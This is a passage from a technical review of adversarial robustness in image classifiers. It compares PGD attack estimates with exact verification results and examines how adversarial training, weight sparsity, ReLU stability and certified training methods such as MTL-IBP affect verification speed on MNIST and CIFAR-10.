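The experiments with exact answers mostly suggest that good attacks miss few examples and that the misses lie close to the edge of the perturbation set. An attack that always finds an example 4% farther away than the nearest one will fail at ε = 0.1 only on images whose minimum distortion is between about 0.096 and 0.1. Marro and Lombardi's seven attacks were that close on average on MNIST. With the 12% gap that Carlini and colleagues measured, the range starts at about 0.088.

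The number of misses then depends on how many images fall within that range. If the distortions of the vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, about 12% would fall within it, close to the one in eight that PGD missed on the fully connected PGD-trained network. The comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differ, but it gives no evidence that adversarial examples were clustered near the 0.1 limit.

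Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that a developer could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible with a minimum distortion just below ε. Such a network would look robust under PGD but be vulnerable on most images. They did not build one, but the definition of robust accuracy does not rule it out.

PGD training might even push a network in this direction unintentionally, since it doesn't directly train against adversarial examples outside PGD's basins. But in experiments by Carlini and colleagues and by Marro and Lombardi, adversarial training made little difference to how close their attacks came to the optimum, which is evidence against a strong effect.

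An evaluator could also detect a weakness just inside the edge of the ε-ball fairly easily, by running the attack with a larger radius. At 1.5 times ε, an image whose minimum distortion is just below ε needs only about two thirds of the allowed change, so PGD should find an adversarial example much more often. If accuracy under attack collapsed as soon as the radius passed ε, the evaluator would have good reason to run a solver. The collapse alone would not prove that PGD had missed adversarial examples within ε, since a network can be robust up to ε and fragile beyond it.

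This check would not have worked on the PGD-trained network in Croce and colleagues' experiment, where many of the adversarial examples that PGD missed were well inside the ball. At a radius of 1.5, the linear-region attack failed on only 129 images. At least 139 images therefore had an adversarial example within 1.5, yet PGD found none for them within 2.0 after 10,000 starts. With a single start, PGD failed on 329 images even at a radius of 3.0, and at least 200 of these had an adversarial example within 1.5.

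So PGD training can produce a network whose gradients are misleading over most of the $\ell_2$ ball. These figures don't show whether this also happens in the $\ell_\infty$ ball that the training covers. An $\ell_2$ change of 2.0 can turn four pixels from black to white, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 forbids, so the training included no such images.

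## Whether and why adversarial training made verification easier

In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, Reluplex completed more searches on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, 81 against 38 in the $\ell_\infty$ distance and 64 against 6 in the $\ell_1$ distance. They wrote that they were still investigating why.

Of the 90 $\ell_\infty$ problems, Reluplex solved 46 only on the adversarially trained network, 3 only on the ordinary one, 35 on both and 6 on neither. The solver is unlikely to have produced such an uneven split by chance, though the sample is small.

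Surprisingly, Reluplex finished more often on the adversarially trained network. On the 35 shared problems, the attack's examples were about four times as far away on that network, so each binary search started from a wider interval and needed about eight solver calls instead of six. The balls were also larger, with a radius of about 0.09 in the first call instead of 0.02, and Reluplex usually slows down steeply as the radius grows.

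### Counting the ReLUs that switch

Carlini and colleagues tested whether the adversarially trained network is easier to verify because it makes less use of the non-linear part of its ReLUs. For each problem, they counted the ReLUs that switched on or off between the original image and the adversarial example. They found no statistically significant difference between the two networks and rejected the explanation.

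Their test compares only two points, while a solver has to handle every ReLU that is unstable anywhere in the ball. The two-input network used to explain the solvers illustrates the difference. The nearest adversarial example to (0.5, 0.5) is (0.375, 0.375). The first ReLU's input, $x_1 - x_2$, is zero at both points, and the second ReLU is on at both, so neither switches and the count is zero. But the first ReLU is unstable over the ball, and the mixed-integer solver had to branch on it. With 784 pixels, the adversarial example lies in only one of a vast number of directions, and the count misses ReLUs that switch only in other directions.

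The two networks' counts also cover different distances, which average 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the adversarially trained one. If about the same number of ReLUs switch on each, the adversarially trained network has fewer switches per unit of distance. With 12 switches on each, for example, the ordinary network would have one for every 0.003 of distance and the adversarially trained network one for every 0.014. Carlini and colleagues did not measure this rate. It is an inference from two of their results, and the lack of a significant difference between the counts does not prove that they were equal.

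If the same holds in other directions, the adversarially trained network has fewer unstable ReLUs within any fixed radius, which should make it easier to verify at a fixed ε. That wouldn't explain the completion rates, because Reluplex searched each network out to its own nearest adversarial example, and at that distance the counts were about the same. The cause must be something not included in the count, such as ReLUs that switch in other directions or the amount of work in each step of the search.

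The $\ell_1$ results are even harder to attribute to greater robustness. Over all 90 problems, the attack's average distance was only 8% larger on the adversarially trained network, but Reluplex completed more than ten times as many searches.

### Sparser weights

A network is sparse if many of its weights are zero or nearly zero. Xiao and colleagues argued that adversarial training promotes sparsity, and a linear model shows why. Suppose the model separates two labels and has the margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$ on images of the first label and the negative of this on images of the second. An attacker adds a change $\delta_j$ of at most ε to each pixel. For an image of the first label, the new margin is

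$$m(x + \delta) = m(x) + \sum_j w_j \delta_j \;\ge\; m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j| .$$

The attacker reaches this lower limit by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, if the pixel limits of 0 and 1 allow it. The same calculation works for the second label, so the worst perturbation always moves the output toward the wrong label by $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which adversarial training has to keep small.

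A penalty on the sum of absolute weights tends to set weights to zero because it pushes a weight toward zero just as strongly when the weight is small, whereas a penalty on squared weights pushes less as the weight shrinks. A weight stays nonzero only if its pixel adds more to the margin than the ε that the attacker gains from it.

Pixels that are black in every training image are an extreme case. In ordinary training without a weight penalty, the gradient for their first-layer weights is exactly zero, so those weights keep their random starting values. In adversarial training, PGD brightens some of these pixels, which makes their random weights harmful, so training shrinks those weights.

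Xiao and colleagues called the effect equivalent to $\ell_1$ regularisation. The two are closely related, but adversarial training puts the $\ell_1$ term inside the loss, where it has less influence on images that the model already classifies with a large worst-case margin, whereas a separate penalty keeps the same strength.

The evidence for deep networks is observational. Xiao and colleagues reported that networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method or with certified training often learn many sparse layers. They saw similar trends in their own networks but gave no figures comparing them with ordinarily trained networks. They also found that adversarial training alone does not make a network sparse enough for efficient exact verification.

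Sparsity can help a solver even if it explores just as many branches, because each linear program is smaller. Sparsity might also explain the $\ell_1$ result. To encode that distance, Reluplex needs an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. If the network gives a pixel almost no weight, changing that pixel adds distance but barely affects the output, so its ReLU should rarely matter. This explanation remains a guess, because Carlini and colleagues did not report how sparse their two networks were.

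The pruning experiment by Tjeng and colleagues on the semidefinite-trained network suggests that sparsity itself speeds up verification. They rescaled the remaining weights to keep each layer's total absolute weight the same. In the first layer, this total fixes the average width of the ReLUs' input ranges, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. Pruning still cut the mean verification time per image from 312 to 70 seconds.

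Tjeng and colleagues gave two possible reasons: a smaller mixed-integer program, and fewer numerical problems from mixing tiny and large coefficients. The scaling also shifted the inputs, so it may have made some ReLUs stable.

Removing 90% of the first layer's weights instead of 80% cut the time further, to 22 seconds. But the share of images with a known adversarial example rose from 14.36% to 17.97%, so some of the speed probably came with a loss of robustness.

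### More stable ReLUs

The total absolute weight also determines whether a first-layer ReLU is stable. If its input is $w \cdot x + b$ and no pixel runs into the limits of its range, the ReLU is stable over the ball exactly when

$$|w \cdot x + b| \;\ge\; \varepsilon \|w\|_1 .$$

Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten divides both sides by ten, so making them smaller doesn't help by itself. For a ReLU to be stable, its input at the original image has to be large compared with its total weight. In the two-input example, the second ReLU has an input of 0.5 and a total weight of 2, so it is stable up to ε = 0.25. The first has an input of 0 and is unstable at every radius.

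Tjeng and colleagues believed that training a network to resist small perturbations makes more of its ReLUs stable. For three of the networks they had tested at ε = 0.1, they varied the radius of the perturbation ball and counted the ReLUs that their verifier could not prove stable. One was the fully connected network trained with PGD, and the other two had certified training.

On the convolutional certified-trained network, the count rose sharply just beyond a radius of 0.102. This fits the network's training, which minimised a bound that is looser when more ReLUs are unstable, and so favoured stable ReLUs up to the training radius of 0.1 but not beyond it. The other two networks showed no sudden rise. A threshold at 0.1 would have been surprising for the PGD-trained network, because PGD training does not use such a bound and the network's training radius was 0.15.

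Tjeng and colleagues based their claim that adversarial training alone makes many more ReLUs stable on the PGD-trained network's curve. The $\ell_1$ penalty already makes that claim uncertain, and they showed no curve for an ordinarily trained network, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase.

Training for robustness can still leave many ReLUs unstable. In the semidefinite-trained network, 298 of the 500 ReLUs are unstable for an average image. Loose bounds cannot explain this, because the network has only one hidden layer, for which interval arithmetic gives exact bounds.

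### Larger margins

A larger worst-case margin can also reduce the solver's work, because the verifier can rule out more wrong labels before any branching. Tjeng and colleagues recorded how many labels their verifier eliminated this way and how many ReLUs were unstable. The table gives averages per MNIST image.

| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
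| Convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 s |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.2 | 4,804 | 116 | 5.84 | 7.3 s |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.3 | 4,804 | 151 | 4.57 | 5.1 s |
| Convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 2.67 | 5.1 s |
| Larger convolutional | Certified, linear bound | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 s |
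| Fully connected, 2 × 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, 1 × 500 | Certified, semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 s |

The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture and are verified at the same ε, but the PGD-trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs as the one with certified training and takes 39 times as long to verify. PGD training may make a network easier to verify than ordinary training does, but certified training makes it far easier still.

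A minority of images cause the slowdown on the PGD-trained network. The solver settled more than half of the images on both networks without branching. It needed at most one branch-and-bound node for 99% of images on the certified-trained network, but explored at least about 3,500 nodes for 5% of images on the PGD-trained network. The 300 images that timed out after 1,200 seconds add about 36 seconds to the PGD-trained network's average, which would have been higher without the time limit.

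These two rows fit both the stability and the margin explanations, because the certified-trained network does better on both measures. The measures are also linked. Unstable ReLUs loosen the bounds on the logits, so the verifier can eliminate fewer labels.

The network trained for ε = 0.4 helps separate the effect of unstable ReLUs from that of the number of labels left. The verifier eliminates fewer labels on it than on the PGD-trained network (2.67 against 3.14), but it has less than a third as many unstable ReLUs, and verifying an image takes 5 seconds instead of 136. Part of this difference comes from the quarter of images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, which need no search. Even if those took no time, the others would average only about 7 seconds. The training method and ε also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of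 unstable ReLUs affects verification time more than the number of labels left.

Unstable ReLUs explain only part of the difference in verification time. The larger convolutional network and the semidefinite-trained network have about the same number, 312 and 298, yet the second takes almost seven times as long to verify. The verifier eliminates nearly seven labels on the first and none on the second, so margins may account for some of the difference. The networks also differ in depth and in the structure of their weights.

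Larger margins cannot explain why Reluplex finished more often on adversarially trained networks for Carlini and colleagues. Their binary search converged on the minimum adversarial distortion, where the worst margin is zero by definition on any network. The last solver calls therefore had almost no margin, however robust the network was. When ε is fixed, a more robust network leaves more images with a clear positive margin, so the solver can close branches earlier.

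### Binarized networks trained at different radii

A better test would vary only the strength of adversarial training and keep the architecture, solver and test radius fixed. Jia and Rinard (2020) came close to this in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, though with a different kind of network. Hidden neurons in a binarized network output only 0 or 1, and each weight in the sparse version they used is −1, 0 or 1. Instead of a ReLU, each hidden neuron uses a threshold on a count of its inputs, so a SAT solver can check robustness. Jia and Rinard extended such a solver to handle these counts directly.

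A small and a large convolutional network were each trained with PGD, once at ε = 0.1 and once at ε = 0.3. The four resulting networks were then verified on MNIST at several radii. The table gives the mean solving time per image in milliseconds.

| Network | Training ε | Zero weights | Test at 0.1 | Test at 0.2 | Test at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 71.3 |
| Small | 0.3 | 94% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
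| Large | 0.1 | 91% | 2.5 | 12.9 | 126.9 |
| Large | 0.3 | 87% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

At a test radius of 0.3, training at the larger radius made verification about 120 times faster on the small network and 33 times faster on the large one. At a test radius of 0.1, verification was not measurably faster on the small network and was 2.5 times faster on the large one. On CIFAR-10, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 made verification only 1.1 to 1.8 times faster.

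Jia and Rinard offered two explanations. The first was that robust networks are less sensitive to changes in the input, so the solver can learn simpler rules about how neurons depend on each other. A SAT solver stores each contradiction it finds as a new rule, and if few neurons can change within the perturbation ball, a short rule may exclude many combinations of neuron values at once. This explanation resembles the stable-ReLU one. The second was that stronger adversarial training usually makes weights sparser.

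Sparsity does not explain Jia and Rinard's results well. After training at 0.3, 87% of the large MNIST network's weights were zero instead of 91%, yet the network was faster to verify at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the large network's share of zero weights rose from 85% to 98%, but verification became at most 1.6 times faster. The total share is a crude measure, because how the zeros are spread over the layers also matters. Still, these results favour the first explanation, which Jia and Rinard considered plausible but did not test directly.

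The large MNIST network also shows that PGD can rank two networks in the wrong order:

| Training ε | PGD, test at 0.1 | Exact, test at 0.1 | PGD, test at 0.3 | Exact, test at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.47% | 91.68% | 86.98% | 40.14% |
| 0.3 | 94.82% | 93.71% | 87.90% | 77.59% |

At a test radius of 0.1, training at the larger radius lowered the PGD estimate by 0.65 points but raised exact robust accuracy by 2.03. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have chosen the less robust network. The estimate and the exact value moved in opposite directions in three of the study's four comparisons at the smallest test radius. In the fourth, both rose. At 0.3, PGD put the two networks within a point of each other, while their exact robust accuracies differed by 37 points. (The solver timed out on one image in 10,000 for the network trained at 0.1.)

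Gaps this large probably reflect how PGD performs on binarized networks more than how it performs in general. A neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attack has to use the gradient of a smooth substitute. Jia and Rinard found that the attack's success rate on one network varied from 19.82% to 23.25% depending on the substitute.

The speed-ups may not carry over to ReLU networks either. Jia and Rinard's networks round the pixels of an MNIST image to multiples of 0.61 before classifying it. At ε = 0.3 or below, a fully black pixel still rounds to 0, so on most digits the attacker cannot affect a large part of the image. Jia and Rinard also reported only one run for each setting.

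### Adversarial training compared with no defence

Jia and Rinard also compared adversarially trained networks with undefended ones on 40 MNIST images, with a limit of one hour per image. On the small network, the solver took about one or two milliseconds with or without adversarial training. On the large network, it was slow in both cases, averaging 2,595 seconds without a defence and 2,443 with adversarial training, and timing out on 70% and 65% of the images, respectively.

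The adversarially trained network took about as long to verify as the undefended one, but apparently at a radius three times as large. The solving times match those the paper gives elsewhere for ε = 0.1 on undefended networks and ε = 0.3 on adversarially trained ones. If the radii did differ, the adversarially trained network might have been faster to verify at the same radius, but the study does not include that comparison.

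High thresholds were the main obstacle on both large networks. The solver can determine the output of a neuron with a threshold of 3 after fixing a few of its inputs, but may have to fix many more for a neuron with a threshold of 100. The average threshold was 119 on the undefended network and 148 on the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training had not removed the problem.

When Jia and Rinard added a training penalty on high thresholds, the average thresholds fell to 3.8 and 2.7, and the solving times fell to 0.664 and 0.005 seconds. The adversarially trained network was now more than 100 times faster to verify, despite having slightly fewer zero weights. A different bottleneck in the network can therefore hide any advantage from adversarial training.

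### Why stability is the best-supported explanation

The experiments suggest that ReLU stability is the main reason adversarially trained networks are easier to verify at a fixed ε. This explanation fits the difference between PGD and certified training on the same architecture, and a similar one fits the binarized networks, even where sparsity decreased. Larger margins probably help too. The evidence is weaker for the completion rates of Carlini and colleagues, because they measured neither the unstable ReLUs over the whole perturbation ball nor the sparsity of the weights.

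Stability and sparsity are hard to separate in ReLU networks because lowering the total weight can promote both. When Xiao and colleagues added an $\ell_1$ penalty to PGD training, the average number of unstable ReLUs fell from 1,518 to 505 on the convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD-trained network of the same shape has 546 unstable ReLUs, close to the figure with the penalty. Much of the stability that Tjeng and colleagues credited to adversarial training may therefore have come from the $\ell_1$ penalty in their training procedure.

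Xiao and colleagues found that solving time correlated strongly with both the number of unstable ReLUs and the sparsity of the weights. These two factors do not fully predict it, though. Some images with few unstable ReLUs still took a long time, and the researchers left the other causes as an open question.

A direct test would be to train one architecture with and without PGD, both times without a weight penalty, then count the unstable ReLUs at several radii and verify both networks at the same ε. This would show how much of any difference in solving time accompanies a difference in stability. None of these studies made that comparison on ReLU networks.

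## Training experiments that separate robustness from ease of verification

Xiao and colleagues tried to make networks easier to verify without making them less robust. They used the same mixed-integer verifier as Tjeng and colleagues, and the same convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. They started with plain PGD training on MNIST at ε = 0.1, then added one method at a time to help the solver. The last column of the table is the mean solving time per image.

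| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust | Undecided | Unstable ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 77.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + $\ell_1$ penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 6.4 s |
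| + stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 0.5 s |

The solver's results in the first row come from the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour each. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The jump from 19% to 82% therefore compares different samples and time limits, but neither difference explains it. With 100 images, the 19% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The plain network had the longer limit and could not have done better with 120 seconds per image.

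Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack stays between 95.0% and 95.4% in all five rows, while provable robust accuracy rises from 19% to 94%. Networks with nearly the same accuracy under attack can therefore differ greatly in how much robustness a solver can prove.

### What each addition changes

The $\ell_1$ penalty has the largest effect, but it makes the weights sparser and the ReLUs more stable at the same time. Small-weight pruning, which sets every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero, comes closer to isolating the effect of sparsity because it leaves the average number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged (505 before, 503 after). It reduces the share of undecided images from 13.8% to 5.8%, the mean solving time by almost half, and the time needed to compute the bounds from 79 to 19 seconds per image. Sparsity therefore seems to help a solver even when stability barely changes.

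ReLU pruning mainly affects stability. Xiao and colleagues counted how often each ReLU was on across the training images. They replaced a ReLU with zero if it was on for fewer than 10% of the images, and with its own input if it was off for fewer than 10%. The solver never has to branch on the replaced ReLUs. Pruning changes the network's function, so the proofs apply only to the pruned network. It reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.05 percentage points.

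When Tjeng and colleagues removed 90% of the first layer's weights from their semidefinite-trained network, the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 0.79%, while the share with a known adversarial example rose from 14.36% to 17.97%. Skipping the rescaling of the remaining weights made little difference to verification times.

The extra adversarial examples do not prove that pruning weakened the network, because the solver may have run out of time before finding them in the unpruned version. The true adversarial error was at most 18.76% after pruning, but could have been as high as 30.81% before. Tjeng and colleagues thought that the heaviest pruning had probably raised the true error, and the error on clean images did rise, from 4.18% to 4.93%. Because this network came from certified training, the test is evidence about sparsity and solvers, but provides little evidence about adversarial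 training.

### A loss that rewards stable ReLUs

The last row of the table adds a term to the training loss that directly rewards stable ReLUs. For a stable ReLU, the bounds $l$ and $u$ on its input have the same sign, so the product $u \cdot l$ is positive. Training cannot use the sign itself because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute:

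$$F(u, l) = -\tanh(1 + u \cdot l).$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so $F$ is close to 1 for a clearly unstable ReLU and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. The training loss includes $F$ for every ReLU, multiplied by a small weight.

Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2. The product of its bounds is −2, and the loss is −tanh(−1) = 0.76. If training raises the lower bound to 0.5, the ReLU becomes stable, the product becomes 1 and the loss falls to −tanh(2) = −0.96. At the starting point, the slope of $F$ is −0.84 in $l$ and 0.42 in $u$, so a gradient step on the bounds would change the lower bound, which is closer to zero, twice as much as the upper bound.

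However, the function is nearly flat for very unstable ReLUs. With bounds of −5 and 5, their product is −25 and the gradient is practically zero, so the loss does almost nothing to make the ReLU stable.

Training recomputes the bounds at every step, so linear programs are too slow. Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which may label a stable ReLU as unstable but never the reverse, so the loss covers every unstable ReLU. They also tightened these bounds by using ReLUs that are always on. For example, if two ReLUs compute $z + 2$ and $2 - z$ for an input $z$ between 0 and 1, their separate ranges are 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so ordinary interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5. Because both ReLUs are always on, $z$ cancels and the sum is exactly 4.

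Xiao and colleagues compared networks trained with the stability loss to control networks trained the same way without it, in five settings across MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks trained with the loss had higher provable robust accuracy than the controls in all five settings with the tighter bounds, but in only two with ordinary interval arithmetic.

On MNIST, the stability loss made solving 13 times faster at ε = 0.1, 8 times at 0.2 and 4 times at 0.3. These figures exclude the time the verifier spends computing bounds, which was four to ten seconds per image on these networks. With that time included, the verifier was 2.4 to 3 times faster. In a separate comparison at ε = 0.1, a larger weight on the stability loss reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without the loss and made solving 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one point.

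Accuracy dropped much more on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Provable robust accuracy rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The average number of unstable ReLUs fell from 666 to 54. Xiao and colleagues suggested that a network may need more unstable ReLUs than this to learn a robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Attack failure and solver failure

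If an image survives PGD but remains unproved, either the solver found an adversarial example that PGD missed or it ran out of time. The published totals for each network limit how many images can fall into each group. If the solver found adversarial examples for more images than PGD did, PGD must have missed at least the difference. Timeouts can account for at most the rest of the unproved images that survived PGD. The table gives these limits in percentage points of the test set.

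| Setting | Network | PGD minus proved | Missed by PGD, at least | Undecided by solver, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Control | 3.54 | 0.67 | 2.87 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | With stability loss | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Control | 6.69 | 2.43 | 4.26 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | With stability loss | 3.35 | 3.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Control | 13.65 | 7.81 | 5.84 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | With stability loss | 11.37 | 10.35 | 1.02 |
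| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Control | 6.05 | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With stability loss | 3.99 | 2.13 | 1.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Control | 24.19 | 0 | 24.19 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With stability loss | 6.51 | 4.04 | 2.47 |

On the CIFAR-10 control network at 8/255, the solver found adversarial examples for fewer images than PGD did. It timed out on 26.37% of the images, including at least 2.18% that PGD had already attacked successfully. A complete verifier with a short time limit can therefore be a weaker attack than PGD, so evaluators should combine the results of both.

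Training with the stability loss eliminates most solver timeouts. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, timeouts account for up to four fifths of the gap between accuracy under PGD and proved accuracy for the control network, but only a sixteenth of the gap for the network trained with the stability loss. PGD still misses some adversarial examples, and at ε = 0.3 these account for nearly all of the difference between 92.05% accuracy under PGD and 80.68% proved accuracy.

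It is unclear whether the stability loss changed the networks' true robustness. At ε = 0.1, the exact robust accuracy lies between 91.58% and 94.45% for the control network, and between 94.33% and 94.38% for the network trained with the stability loss. The second range lies inside the first, so the control network could be slightly more robust or almost three percentage points less robust. The ranges overlap in the same way in the other four settings. Xiao and colleagues attributed the near-tripling of provable robust accuracy at 8/255 mainly to faster solving, which is consistent with all of these ranges.

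The results with the stability loss also cover MNIST networks without certified training at ε above 0.1, which Tjeng and colleagues did not test. The solver leaves so few images undecided here that PGD's miss rate is known almost exactly. Among the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example, PGD failed to find one for about 18% at ε = 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and two thirds at 0.3. Tjeng and colleagues had found miss rates of 11%, 18% and 21% on certified-trained networks of the same architecture.

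PGD can therefore overestimate the robustness of a small PGD-trained MNIST network by more than ten points. PGD also missed at least 56% of the vulnerable images on the control network at ε = 0.3, so the stability loss is not the main reason. Overfitting to the training attack would explain why PGD did worse on these networks than on certified-trained ones, but the two studies may also have used different PGD settings. Xiao and colleagues describe theirs only as a strong 40-step attack. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on Mądry and colleagues' larger network at the same ε, so a longer attack would probably have reduced the overestimate here too.

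A larger network can be more accurate under attack but harder to verify. Xiao and colleagues also trained a six-layer network with the stability loss at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy under PGD was 93.25%, compared with 92.05% for the small network. However, the solver proved it robust on only 59.6% of the first 1,000 images and left 24.1% undecided. These results cannot determine whether the larger network is more robust than the small one.

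### Training on attacks and bounds together

The stability loss changes individual ReLUs and leaves the solver to work out what follows for the label. Later methods put a provable bound on the margin itself into the training loss, next to the attack. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that very simple mixtures of the two work well. Write $\ell(m)$ for the loss at a margin $m$, $m_{\text{adv}}$ for the margin at the point the attack finds, and $\underline m$ for the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives over the whole perturbation set. With more than two labels there is one margin for each wrong label, and the formulas work in the same way. Their two main methods are

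$$\text{CC-IBP:} \quad \ell\big((1-\alpha)\, m_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \underline m\big), \qquad \text{MTL-IBP:} \quad (1-\alpha)\,\ell(m_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\ell(\underline m).$$

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic layer by layer. CC-IBP mixes the adversarial and IBP margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes a loss from each margin and mixes the losses. Both methods reduce to plain adversarial training at α = 0 and to certified training with IBP at α = 1.

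The two-input network used to explain the solvers has a worst margin of 0.05 at ε = 0.1, which an attack can find at the corner (0.4, 0.4). Its interval bound is −0.15. For two labels, the usual loss at margin m is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which gives 0.668 at the attack's margin and 0.771 at the bound. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP uses a margin of −0.05, for a loss of 0.718, and MTL-IBP averages the two losses to get 0.720. Both are above the true worst-case loss of 0.668, so training would still favor a tighter bound even though the network is already robust at this point.

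A small α can be enough. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that MTL-IBP reached the best compromise between clean and verified accuracy with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at ε = 8/255. A weight below 1% can still have a noticeable influence because interval bounds are loose and the loss computed from them can be very large.

De Palma and colleagues compared the mixed loss with a branch-and-bound verifier's estimates of the true worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The values of α that gave the best compromises produced training losses above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255, so the best α was not the one that approximated the worst-case loss most closely. This makes sense if training with the bound helps partly by making the network easier to verify, which a more accurate estimate would not necessarily do.

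### The same attack estimate with and without proofs

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained the same seven-layer architecture with plain PGD and with several certified methods, which they tuned systematically. They tried to prove robustness with a newer complete verifier. The table compares PGD with MTL-IBP, one of the certified methods. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs with 200 labels.

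| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.44% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
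| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD-trained and MTL-IBP networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, 35.93% and 36.02% respectively. The verifier proved 35.41% of the images robust for the MTL-IBP network, so its exact robust accuracy is between 35.41% and 36.02%. The PGD-trained network's exact robust accuracy could be anything up to 35.93%.

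The "about 0" entries are weak evidence because they mean only that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could prove a quarter of all images robust within that limit would still prove none of ten random ones about 6% of the time. Mao and colleagues also used different attacks for the two kinds of training. They used AutoAttack on the PGD-trained networks, and PGD combined with the verifier's own search for counterexamples on the others. They judged the two attacks about equally strong, but a difference of 0.09 points between the networks is not meaningful.

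On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 93.90% of images were proved robust for the MTL-IBP network, while 93.83% survived the attack on the PGD-trained network. The first figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second an upper bound, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust by at least 0.07 percentage points. In the other four tests, the PGD-trained network could be the more robust one. A stronger form of adversarial training called EDAC kept 42.48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, above every certified method in the comparison. The verifier proved none of the first ten images robust for the EDAC network either.

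Higher provable accuracy came with lower clean accuracy, which was 24 points lower with MTL-IBP than with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argued that such comparisons depend too much on the single setting chosen for each method. They ran 300 trials per method and benchmark, and kept the settings where neither clean nor provable accuracy could be raised without lowering the other. Some of these settings matched the provable accuracy of earlier results closely and had higher clean accuracy, so the figures of Mao and colleagues may overstate the loss of clean accuracy. At 8/255 the certified training methods differed little, and plain interval training was still competitive.

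Kaulen and colleagues also found that tuning on the test set, a common practice in the field, inflates results. On CIFAR-10, settings tuned on separate validation images always gave worse trade-offs between clean and provable accuracy. The researchers deliberately left plain adversarial training out of their search, which gives high clean accuracy but extremely low provable accuracy. At 8/255, for example, they only considered settings with at least 25% provable accuracy.

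Giving the verifier more time made little difference on these networks. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the set of best settings stayed the same, and the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours.

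## What newer verifiers show on larger adversarially trained networks

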